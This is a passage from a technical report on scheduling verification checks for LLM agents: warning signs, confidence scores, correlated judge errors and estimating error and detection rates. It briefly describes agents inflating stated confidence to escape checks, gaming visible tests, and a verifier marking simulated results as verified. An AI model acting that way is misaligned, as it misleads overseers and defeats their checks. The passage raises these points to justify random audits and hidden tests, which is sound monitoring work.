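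Reading a single sign saves only a little work over a whole run. If the agent redoes work from the first error, checks every 20 steps and reads the 60% sign halfway between checks, the standard run takes about 79 steps of work, compared with 80 for the best fixed schedule. With full rollback, checking every 12 steps and reading the sign after six takes 87 steps, compared with 88 for the best fixed schedule. Reading the sign must also take less work than it saves.

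Several readings can provide more evidence than one if they are independent. Two independent appearances of the 60% sign raise p from 0.18 to 0.89. But if the sign appears again only because the same odd tool output is still in the context, p should stay at 0.57, its value after the first appearance. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that similarly adds up evidence from each step into a probability that the final answer is right, and calls for more verification when that probability is uncertain.

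### Confidence as a warning sign

The easiest warning sign to obtain is the agent's own stated confidence. Suppose 18 of 100 pieces of work are wrong, and a person has time to review ten. Reviewing ten at random finds 1.8 of the wrong ones on average. Reviewing the ten with the lowest stated confidence does better only if errors are more common among those ten than in the full 100. It does about as well as random review if agents state nearly the same confidence every time, because the ranking is then close to arbitrary, and it does worse if agents are most confident when they are wrong.

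That last case does occur. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) cites recent evidence that models' stated confidence is systematically inaccurate and, on hard tasks, inversely related to accuracy.

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) tests an alternative for agents whose internal probabilities are hidden from the user. A second, usually smaller model reads the same context and the proposed action, and the system takes a score from that model's probabilities, such as the probability of "yes" when asked whether the action is correct.

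They measured how good such scores were by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. (For a sign that either appears or doesn't, AUROC is ½ + (u − s)/2, so the 60% sign has an AUROC of 0.75.) On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, the agent's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.598 and a second model reached 0.825. This result is close to the best case. Across five other sets of tasks, the second model's yes-or-no verdict beat stated confidence by only 0.022 on average.

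Asking the agent again and looking for disagreement worked poorly for the most consistent models. They repeated the same call 94% to 96% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, so agreement scored 0.57 to 0.62. The second model's probabilities scored 0.72 to 0.77 on the same calls.

When the agent carried out only the half of its calls that the second model scored higher and referred the rest to a person, the share of correct calls among those carried out rose by 5 to 30 percentage points. In another test, the system returned the score to the agent along with the tool's result, and the share of tasks solved rose by 12 points on one benchmark and 14 on another. Any number might prompt an agent to reconsider, so Zhao, Pandey and Misra also tried random scores. The real scores did better than the random ones by about 8 points where errors were silent.

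### Predicting that a run will fail

Other systems are designed to predict from the first part of a run whether it will fail, and many have reported AUROC values of 0.85 to 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such values can come almost entirely from recognising hard tasks.

In their example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate scores 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.50, because every attempt gets the same number. In the large collections of runs they studied, over 99.9% of the comparisons used to compute the usual score were between different tasks or different agents.

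When the comparison was limited to attempts by the same agent at the same task, early predictors, including published monitoring systems and predictors that read the model's internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. A sign that appears in 20% of flawed runs and 10% of sound ones has an AUROC of 0.55, and in the earlier table it saved only 0.1 steps per decision.

However, predicting failure is harder than detecting an error that has already happened. A standard run has a 10% chance of having gone wrong after five steps and a 70% chance of going wrong eventually. At that point, a perfect detector of existing errors would flag 14% of the runs that eventually fail, and its AUROC for predicting failure would be 0.57. Low early scores for predicting failure therefore don't alone show that signs of existing errors are weak.

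Scores from late in a run are more informative. For three Llama-3 models, a predictor's score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, among runs that lasted at least that long. But for Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model, one monitor's score stayed below 0.58 even at the end of the run, when every error had already happened. Across 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict for more capable models. The weakest model's predictor scored 0.83, while those of the two strongest scored 0.44 and 0.49. A warning sign that works for one model may therefore stop working after a switch to a better model.

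Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also used recorded runs to simulate stopping those that looked likely to fail. For one model, stopping runs this way solved more tasks within a fixed budget only if the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. A trigger for checks can be much less accurate, because a false alarm adds one unnecessary check instead of discarding a whole run.

Predictions of task difficulty are still useful for setting a fixed schedule, even if they can't identify which attempt at a hard task will fail.

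### Agents that check selectively

Several systems from 2026 use triggers to decide when to run a more expensive check. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) derives nearly the same rule as above. If a critique costs c, corrects a mistaken action with probability ρ, and each correction gains γ, the agent should request one when the probability of a mistake exceeds c/(ργ). The agent cannot observe this probability, so it uses the model's uncertainty about its next action instead. It requests a critique when the model's probabilities are spread over many actions or the top two are nearly tied.

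They tested this on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with a small model as both agent and critic.

| Critique | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.0% | 50,000 |
| At every step | 62.0% | 282,000 |
| When the agent is uncertain | 78.3% | 56,000 |

All three versions also trained the agent on its own successful runs during the test. This training alone does not explain the gain, since the version without critiques solved only 33.0%. Critiques at every step probably did worse because the critic sometimes made false rejections, replacing a correct action with a wrong one. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right moments and how much from having fewer critiques. A version with the same number of critiques at random steps would show this.

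Zou and colleagues ran a closer comparison with their coding agent. The agent compared five candidate actions either at every fifth step or only in the closing phase of a task, and each rule was run once on the same number of tasks, 500. The fixed schedule solved 75.0% of tasks at 1.39 times the usual cost, and the closing-phase rule solved 76.6% at 1.29 times. The closing-phase rule looks more efficient because it covered 4% of steps instead of 21%, but its cost excludes the model that identified the phases. The difference in tasks solved could be due to chance.

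In the final system, a small model scores each proposed action, and the agent considers alternatives only if the score is low. The threshold for the main model was chosen using some of the same tasks it was tested on, so its results may be overstated. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used a common threshold without further tuning. The share of tasks solved rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost, while comparing actions at every step raised the cost to about double or more with almost no improvement. These costs again exclude the small model, which scores every action in the selective system.

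Selective checking can also help with mathematical reasoning. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026), a small model proposed several possible next steps for each of 500 problems. A program discarded invalid steps, ranked the rest and varied how many it sent to a verifier depending on how uncertain the choice seemed. This method solved 55.2% of the problems with an average of 44.8 verifier calls. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, solved 51.8% with 64 calls. The selective method therefore used 30% fewer calls, although the abstract gives the reduction as 44%.

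A version that verified a fixed number of candidates used 54 calls and also solved 51.8%. Qu attributes the difference between this version and the full system to the variable number of checks. But the full system also had a better method of ranking candidates, so the ablation does not isolate the benefit of varying the number of checks.

Acting on a warning can also do harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which a critic predicted failures well but lowered the success rate when it intervened, because it disrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded. They also describe FailFast–RestartSmart, which restarts runs that seem likely to fail and reduces token use by 15% to 20%. It raises no alarms during the first 20 steps, when there is little evidence of whether a run will fail.

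### Why some scheduled and random checks should remain

Even a good warning sign misses some errors, so the agent still needs scheduled checks to catch them. Suppose a sign reveals 60% of errors as soon as they happen and never reveals the other 40%. We can then treat the first group as crashes and the second as silent errors. With an error rate of 2% and V = 2, the formula for mixed errors gives an interval of √(4/(0.012 + 0.016)) ≈ 12 steps, compared with 10 without the sign. The agent can therefore drop only about one scheduled check in six.

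The overhead falls from 40% to about 33%, before counting the checks triggered by the warning sign. If the sign also appeared at 10% of correct steps and each appearance led to a check, those checks would add about 20 percentage points, much more than the roughly 7 points saved.

Random checks also show how well the sign works. Suppose there are 1,000 decisions, each made after ten unchecked steps. The 60% sign appears in about 191 cases, of which 110 are wrong. Someone who checks only these cases would see an error rate of 57%, when the true rate is 18%, and would learn nothing about the 73 errors that occurred without the sign. If the harness also checks a random 5% of the other cases, it will find about four errors in 40 checks. Multiplying that count by 20 gives a fair estimate of the number of errors the sign misses.

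This weighting is necessary because simple estimates from selective audits can settle on the wrong value no matter how many audits there are, as *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (2026) proves. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a small sample is enough to estimate accuracy if it covers every level of stated confidence. On a test where GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of questions correctly, 200 human labels gave estimates with almost no bias and a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points when each confidence level was sampled in proportion to its size. The typical error was 4.6 points when equal numbers were sampled from each level.

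Random checks are also harder for an agent to avoid. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents systematically overstated their confidence when the confidence they stated influenced later allocation decisions. An agent could have a similar incentive if it learns that stating high confidence leads to fewer checks. The paper's proposed remedy relies on audits whose timing does not depend on the agent's stated confidence.

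## Assumptions that agent runs violate

The formulas for placing checks make six assumptions: retries are independent, checkers and workers make unrelated mistakes, every step is either right or wrong, an error lasts until something catches it, the planner knows the steps in advance, and checking doesn't change how the worker behaves. Agents violate all six to some degree. Some violations barely change the best placement, but one can make the expected cost of a run infinite.

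### Ninety-five failed runs

The most detailed evidence on several of these assumptions comes from Wang and colleagues, who traced 95 failed runs to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The runs come from public collections and cover six multi-agent systems that answer questions or write programs. In most of them, either one agent directs several specialists or a manager assembles a team of experts for the task. A language model read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. Wang and colleagues checked 11 disputed cases by hand but have not yet done a broader human check. The systems are older than today's agents, so current error patterns may differ.

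The faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Most were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) or invented facts or results (26%). In ten runs, the manager had given its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents who did the work never saw the real question.

In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

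Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent repeated the same loop in another form.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to shared state that a local restore doesn't reset. Nobody reran the agents, so these counts are judgements about what would have happened.

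### Retries that fail for the same reason

The rollback formulas assume that every attempt at a segment succeeds with the same probability P, so the average number of attempts is 1/P. But some segments are harder than others, as Zhao and colleagues found with GPT-6 Astra's arithmetic chains, and an agent that rolls back faces the same difficulty again.

Such differences always raise the expected number of attempts. Ten steps with a 2% error rate pass 82% of the time, which takes 1.22 attempts on average if all segments are alike. If nine tenths of segments pass 90% of the time and the rest pass 10% of the time, the average pass rate is still 82%, but the average number of attempts is

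0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2.

If even a few segments never pass, the average run length is infinite. If 2% of segments never pass, about 11% of standard six-segment runs would never end.

A segment can fail every time because the checkpoint already contains a bad plan, as in many of the 56 runs, or because the agent repeats itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes coding agents that repeat failed tool calls and reread the same files as their conversations grow longer. The check can also be at fault, since one that wrongly rejects a right answer may well reject the next right answer too. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined eight answers by a small model to each of many problems and found that the verifier's mistakes on the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much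 information as 1.7 independent ones.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models estimated the same quantity several times, their answers scattered almost independently around an average that had its own error. More attempts reduce the scatter but not the shared error.

The agent therefore needs a limit on attempts and a fallback for when it reaches the limit. It could hand the segment to a stronger model or a person, or go further back and make a new plan. The table assumes that 2% of ten-step segments can never pass, that the others pass 82% of the time, that each attempt takes 12 steps, including the check, and that escalation always works.

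| Rejections in a row | Chance that the segment can never pass | Escalate if that takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 15 steps |
| 1 | 10% | 16 steps |
| 2 | 38% | 24 steps |
| 3 | 77% | 64 steps |

If escalation takes as much effort as 40 steps, the agent should make three attempts and then escalate.

Limiting the number of attempts does little harm if retries are in fact independent. Zhao and colleagues derive the error rate for an agent that keeps its last attempt when the check has rejected all of them. With a check on each step that catches 70% of errors and rejects 10% of correct work, a limit of three attempts raises the chance of keeping a wrong step from 0.68% to 0.69%.

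A rough forecast of a run's length doesn't require errors to be independent. If the error rate stays between 1% and 4% in every situation, including after each rollback, the standard run with a check every ten steps takes between 80 and 108 steps on average, however the errors depend on one another. A run with a segment that always fails doesn't meet this condition.

Dependent retries are a reason to place checks close to hard steps. Suppose the fifth step of a ten-step segment succeeds only one time in five. With a single check at the end, the segment takes 72 steps on average, because every failure at the hard step also repeats the nine easy ones. Adding checks just before and just after the hard step reduces the average to 29. If nobody knows which step is hard, the agent can split a segment in half after a check rejects it twice.

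### Blind spots that checks share

If one check misses 30% of errors, t independent checks miss 0.3^t of them. This requires every check to have a fresh chance at every error. Suppose instead that 15% of errors are invisible to all checks of the same kind. One check still misses 30%, but t checks miss

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176^t,

which never falls below 15%. The last two columns apply this to the standard run of 60 steps, when each check also rejects 10% of right work.

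| Checks per step | Errors missed if checks are independent | Errors missed if 15% are invisible | Runs that end wrong if checks are independent | Runs that end wrong if 15% are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 13% | 23% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 4% | 23% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% | 2% | 24% |

With the blind spot, a third check is almost useless and a fourth does slight harm, because it rejects more correct work and hardly any more incorrect work. A weaker check of a different kind can be better than repeating the first. A second check that catches only half of all errors, but misses them independently of the first, leaves 15% undetected, compared with 18% when the first check is repeated.

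The 15% figure is an assumption, but it is close to a measured value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. An average model was wrong about 325 times, so roughly 16% of its mistakes were on questions that the other eight also got wrong. Many of the questions divided human annotators, which may have raised this share.

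The same paper converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli's judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine of them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation was 0.21, and ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

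Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than you might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they had different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred on legal questions picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

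Models seem to be especially poor at checking their own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as solvers and checkers. Self-checks improved results least, and checks by a model from another family improved them most. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer reasoning models already check themselves while they work; one family, Qwen3, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its answers. If they do, the errors that remain are mostly ones the model can't detect. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias when models checked answers to questions about medical images. They accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even though nothing identified which model had written an answer.

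The errors a model misses when checking work can also differ from the errors it makes when producing it. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs but overlooked many errors of these kinds when it checked proofs. A planner therefore can't infer what a model will miss as a checker from the mistakes in its own work.

For programs, the evidence is more encouraging. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment using 48 programs that coding agents wrote from the same specification. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated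 Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected from independent failures. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was less than 30%.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A task description that misleads every worker will probably also mislead a checker that reads it.

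As with other dependent checks, the remedy is to measure how much wrong work passes the whole set. Zhao and colleagues' checker missed natural errors and artificially planted ones at different rates, so a single miss rate would not have described it. Shared blind spots are also a reason to repeat fewer checks at the same point and use the effort saved on checks that rely on other evidence, such as running the program or looking up the record the agent claims to have changed.

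### Steps that are neither right nor wrong

A clumsy design decision can make later work harder without making success impossible. The models cannot represent such a step, because every state in them is either correct or incorrect.

Even in failed runs, it can be hard to say which step was wrong. Wang and colleagues compared the language model's choice of step with an earlier human label in 88 runs. The two matched in 45% of the runs and were within one step in 59%. In the longer runs by teams with a fixed set of specialists, they were within one step in 45%. They differed partly because the human label marked the step whose correction would have saved the run, while the model searched for the earliest fault that led to the failure.

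This uncertainty affects the choice of where to go back to more than the choice of how often to check. If one definition gives an error rate of 2% and another gives 3%, the best interval in the standard case is nine or seven steps respectively, and the cost is nearly the same for both intervals. But redoing the work from the first error requires knowing which step that error occurred in.

One repair is to grade states by the agent's chance of finishing the task from there. Suppose this chance was 90% at the last checkpoint, ten steps ago, and is 70% now. Going back raises it by 20 percentage points, which is worthwhile if avoiding a failed run is worth more than 50 steps of work. *PIVOT* used a rough version of this measurement when it resumed failed travel-planning runs from successive points.

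If quality declines gradually, a check soon after the decline begins may find nothing. Checks then need to be further apart, and the agent should keep several old checkpoints, as in Benoit and colleagues' method for errors that take time to become visible.

### Errors that later steps correct

The rollback formulas treat errors as permanent unless a check catches them. But agents correct some errors without a scheduled check, as the planted-fault experiments by Ro and colleagues showed for workflows. This also happened in most of the 11 failed runs where the language model placed the decisive fault later than the human annotator had. In those runs, the human had marked a real error, but the agents had repaired it, and a different fault caused the failure.

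Self-correction can change the best placement completely. Suppose that after an error, each further step has a 10% chance of putting it right. The probability that unchecked work is wrong is then

ε/(ε + 0.1) × [1 − (0.9 − ε)^k]

after k steps. With ε = 0.02, it levels off at about 17%, whereas without self-correction it reaches 70% by step 60. A check every ten steps then leads to an expected cost of 82 steps, and a single check at the end to 74. Intermediate checks would make the agent redo work that it was about to fix anyway.

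Errors probably don't all heal at the same rate. An agent will probably notice a missing file when it tries to open it, but it may never notice that it misread the request. In 74 of the 95 failed runs, the agents kept the faulty state and used it again, though failed runs contain more of the errors that last. The planner can allow for the different rates by counting only lasting errors in ε. If half of all errors disappear within a step or two, the lasting error rate in the standard case is 1%, and the best interval rises from nine steps to 13.

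### A path that the agent chooses as it goes

White's and Raviv's networks need a list of the operations, with the cost and error rate of each. Most agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one, so no such list exists at the start.

The interval formula is less affected than the networks when the steps aren't known in advance, because the best interval doesn't depend on the length of the run. The agent can still use a network by listing the steps it currently expects and solving the problem again whenever the plan changes. A simpler fix is to tie some checks to events instead of step numbers. The harness could run a check when the agent adopts or replaces a plan, when it declares part of the task finished, and before it does something irreversible.

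The number of steps also depends on the errors themselves, since a stuck agent keeps going, so a long run is a useful warning sign. Suppose a task should take 20 steps, and 10% of sound runs and 60% of flawed ones are still going at step 30. At an error rate of 2% per step, a third of runs are flawed after 20 steps. By Bayes' rule, a run still going at step 30 has a 75% probability of being flawed. In 40% of the failed runs, the language model judged that a rule for detecting stalled work would have reached the fault.

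A run can also end before its planned last step. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 runs by Magentic-One, one of the six systems, for crashes in which the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the agent in charge. This search, which didn't rely on the language model's annotations, found such crashes in 26 runs. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A crash like this bypasses the final check if the agent is supposed to call it, so the harness should run that check on whatever is about to reach the user.

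### Workers that react to checks

Measuring a metal part doesn't usually change how the machine makes the next one. But when a check rejects an agent's work, the rejection often goes into the agent's context, so the next attempt differs from a fresh one.

In the standard case with a check every ten steps, first attempts succeed 82% of the time and the expected work is 88 steps. If the feedback made the second attempt always succeed, the expected work would fall only to 85 steps. If it confused the agent so that later attempts succeeded half the time, the expected work would rise to 98. Good feedback saves much more with a single check at the end, where perfect feedback would cut the expected work from 208 steps to 106. Useful feedback therefore weakens the case for frequent checks, although a check about every 11 steps would still be best in this example.

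The responses in the failed runs suggest that feedback often falls well short of that. A message that only prompts a new action leaves the false statement in the agent's context. It would be safer for the harness to remove or correct the statement that failed the check before the agent continues.

An agent may also behave differently because it expects a check. If it became less careful and its error rate rose from 2% to 3%, a run with a check every ten steps would take 98 steps instead of 88, and the best interval would fall from nine steps to seven. An agent that can read the test suite might write code that passes the tests without doing the task, which would lower d. The planner should therefore measure ε and d with the intended checks in place and keep some of the final tests hidden from the agent.

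### Early checks on plans and task statements

A wrong plan violates several of these assumptions at once. Retries repeat it, other agents share it, and checks that compare each piece of work with the plan will pass. Checking the plan itself can prevent this, provided the checker reads the user's original request, not just the agent's version of it. In the ten runs where the manager passed on the wrong task, comparing the user's request with the manager's version might have been enough to catch the error.

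Checking the plan can be worthwhile even if few plans are bad. Suppose the check takes two steps of work and catches 70% of bad plans, and that a bad plan wastes the 60 steps that follow. The check then saves work on average if more than about 5% of plans are bad. If a bad plan wastes 600 steps, the threshold is about 0.5%.

Some newer evidence supports checking at this level. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 pursued the wrong objective or misread the problem in 41 of the 94 proofs it got wrong. For a second model, which had more failures, these errors accounted for 27% of them. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to judge which measures would have addressed the fault in each failed run. It judged that writing down the task's goal and limits at the start would have done so in 67% of the runs, and that an independent judge that read the unused evidence would have done so in 74%.

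However, data from failed runs alone aren't enough to determine where checks belong. The early median of 18% doesn't establish that early steps are more error-prone, because a constant error rate could produce the same figure. If each of 60 steps has a 2% chance of error, the median first error in runs that go wrong comes about 36% of the way through. If that error then sends the agent into loops that double the length of the run, the same step is only 18% of the way through.

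Failed runs also don't show how often a check would interrupt work that was going to succeed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and 40 of the failures began with a bad plan. If those were the only bad plans, a perfect check would stop 40 runs and might save all of them. But if another 160 runs began with equally bad plans and the agents recovered, the check would stop 200 runs to prevent the same 40 failures. The failed runs are identical in both cases, so to distinguish the cases, someone would have to annotate successful runs as well, or run the same tasks with and without the check.

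## Measuring error rates, detection and cost

To place checks, a planner needs the agent's error rate per step (ε), the check's detection and false-reject probabilities (d and f), and its cost (V). Published figures are only a starting point, because all four depend on the agent, the harness and the tasks. The planner's own logs are better evidence if they include both successful and failed runs.

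### Counting first errors

To estimate ε, draw runs at random from the logs, read each one up to its first error, and stop there. Then

ε ≈ (number of first errors) / (number of steps read),

where the steps read include the wrong one. In the standard case, 100 unchecked runs give about 70 first errors in 3,500 steps, or 2%. Nobody has to read the other 2,500 steps.

Counting every error gives a higher figure, because errors come in clusters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used runs in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, it was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time. In a long run with these rates, about 5% and 11% of all steps would be wrong, and a planner who used those shares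 as ε would check too often. (Even 3.0% and 5.3% are not quite ε, because some of the correct steps came after an earlier mistake.)

Annotators need a written rule for what counts as an error. Rahman and colleagues defined an error as a decision that changes something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently marked the first error in each run. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained an error and 0.73 on which step it was. But about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually, so a rate of first errors cannot represent those runs.

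A language model can speed up the labelling. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 coding-agent runs, totalling more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited its evidence, then two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.78 and 0.94, though some of it may come from both having read the same draft.

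Their main label marks the decisive error, which determined the failure but is not always the first error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) similarly defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the chance of success from different points in a run by continuing the run several times from each point. In 47 runs of 40 to 100 steps, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through. Such reruns take far more compute than reading a log, but they directly test whether an error lasts.

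Agents fix many of their own errors. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error, and *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 36.9% of successful research runs. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents that made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time in software engineering but only 19% in computer use. Only lasting errors should count towards ε, so annotators should record whether the agent corrected each error without a check.

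Estimating ε with a 95% margin of error of m requires reading about 1.96² × ε(1 − ε)/m² steps. For an ε of 0.02 and a margin of 0.005, that is about 3,000 steps, or about 86 runs in the standard case, containing about 60 first errors. The calculation assumes independent steps, so 86 runs on different tasks are better than 86 runs on the same five tasks.

### Why success rates mislead

The compounding formula can be used to estimate the error rate per step, ε, without any labelling. If a share S of n-step runs succeeds, then ε = 1 − S^(1/n). This works only if all tasks have the same error rate. In the earlier mixture, half of all tasks have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 5%. The average is 3%, but the estimate changes with task length.

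| Steps per run | Share of runs that succeed | Error rate from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | 2.6% |
| 60 | 30% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 7% | 1.3% |

The agent is the same in every row. In long runs, nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, so the result moves towards the error rate on those tasks.

Pooled counts of first errors have the same problem to a lesser degree. In this mixture, they give 2.2% for 60-step runs, because reading stops early in the hard runs. A planner should estimate ε separately for each kind of task and average the results, which here gives 3%, the average rate that an agent with rollback faces.

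### Updating the estimate

Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating them with a Beta–Bernoulli model, which treats the starting belief as if it were data. Suppose the benchmark suggests an error rate of 2%, and the planner gives this as much weight as 2 errors in 100 steps. If the agent then makes 16 first errors in 400 steps, the new estimate is

(2 + 16)/(100 + 400) = 3.6%,

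with a 95% range of about 2% to 5%. If the planner had given the benchmark the weight of 1,000 steps, the estimate would be 2.6%. Zhou and colleagues leave open how much weight is right. A small weight seems sensible when the benchmark tasks differ from the agent's real work.

The new data must come from reliable labels. With a fallible check, the share of rejected steps is r = εd + (1 − ε)f, and solving for ε gives

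ε = (r − f)/(d − f).

This correction is unreliable when errors are rare. With ε = 0.02, d = 0.7 and f = 0.1, the check rejects 11.2% of steps, mostly by mistake. If the planner assumes f is 0.10 but it is really 0.11, the formula estimates an error rate of 3.6% instead of the true 2%. The correction works better for whole segments, because a larger share of them is wrong.

It also fails if d and f change from one set of runs to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three model judges on web tasks. The judges rejected 12% to 16% of successful runs in the shortest third of runs, and 52% to 82% in the longest third. The longest runs may differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause. But if f does grow with segment length, false rejections are a reason to check more often.

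Ameur and colleagues recommend that people label a random sample of runs, and that the differences between their labels and the judge's verdicts be used to correct the overall estimate. In a simulation with four agents, this method kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points, while the simple correction was off by up to 24.5 points.

### Natural errors and planted ones

Estimating a detection probability of 0.7 to within 0.1 takes about 80 known errors. If 2% of steps contain errors, finding 80 that occurred naturally means labelling about 4,000 steps. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers.

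Planting errors is quicker. An experimenter takes a run known to be correct, introduces one fault, and gives both versions to the check. The rejection rate on the faulty copies estimates d, and the rate on the originals estimates f. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why both are necessary. In a simulated customer-support desk, a judge with 14 billion parameters was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of planted fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same input for the faulty runs as for the originals. It rejected between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs and rejected the originals just as often, so the rate on the faulty runs alone would have looked like partial detection.

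When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it rejected all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Even so, f could still be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. Confirming that a partial check meets the earlier limit on f of about 1% for a very reliable agent takes more data, about 370 correct segments with no false alarms.

Runs must be correct before errors are planted in them. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the runs of agents that work with medical records. In 38 runs, the planted error was skipping a required laboratory check, and the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38. Because the grader can miss such errors, Ghafouri used only original runs that passed both the grader and a stricter check of each step. The study also includes 60 harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to test whether judges react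 to the error or to any change.

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Mohammadi found that the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases (88%) in which the agent stopped too early. When a model ran the support desk, 13 of its 60 runs failed in a similar way, and the judge caught only six (46%). In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then gave a reply that sounded like a solution. The agent never did this in the planted cases. The gap between the two rates is large, although the second is very uncertain because it is based on only 13 cases.

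The mix of planted faults also affects the measured d. Suppose a check catches 95% of wrong values and 30% of misread instructions. Planting equal numbers of each gives d = 0.63, but if four in five natural errors are misread instructions, the true figure is 0.43. Ro and colleagues matched the proportions of their planted faults to those of observed failures, which solves this problem but doesn't make any single fault more realistic. Labelling even 20 or 30 natural errors would show whether the planted ones are much too easy to catch.

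### Two judges without an answer key

Comparing the errors found by two fallible judges gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose they read the same logs, and a person confirms that every error they report is real. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 35, and 28 of these are the same. The second judge found 28 of the first judge's 40 errors, or 70%. If it also finds 70% of all errors, the total is 35/0.7 = 50. By the same reasoning, the first judge finds 28/35 = 80% of all errors. Together they found 47 different errors, so both missed about three.

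This reasoning requires the judges to miss errors independently. Suppose there are actually 60 errors, ten of which neither judge can detect. The lists and the estimate of 50 stay the same, but the true detection rates are 67% and 58% instead of 80% and 70%. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimated total too low and the estimated detection rates too high.

A person can test for this by reading a random sample of the steps that neither judge flagged. If the logs contain 3,000 steps, 300 unflagged steps would contain 0.3 errors on average if there are 50 errors in total, and 1.3 if there are 60. Finding two or more errors in the sample would be a clear warning, but finding none would prove little.

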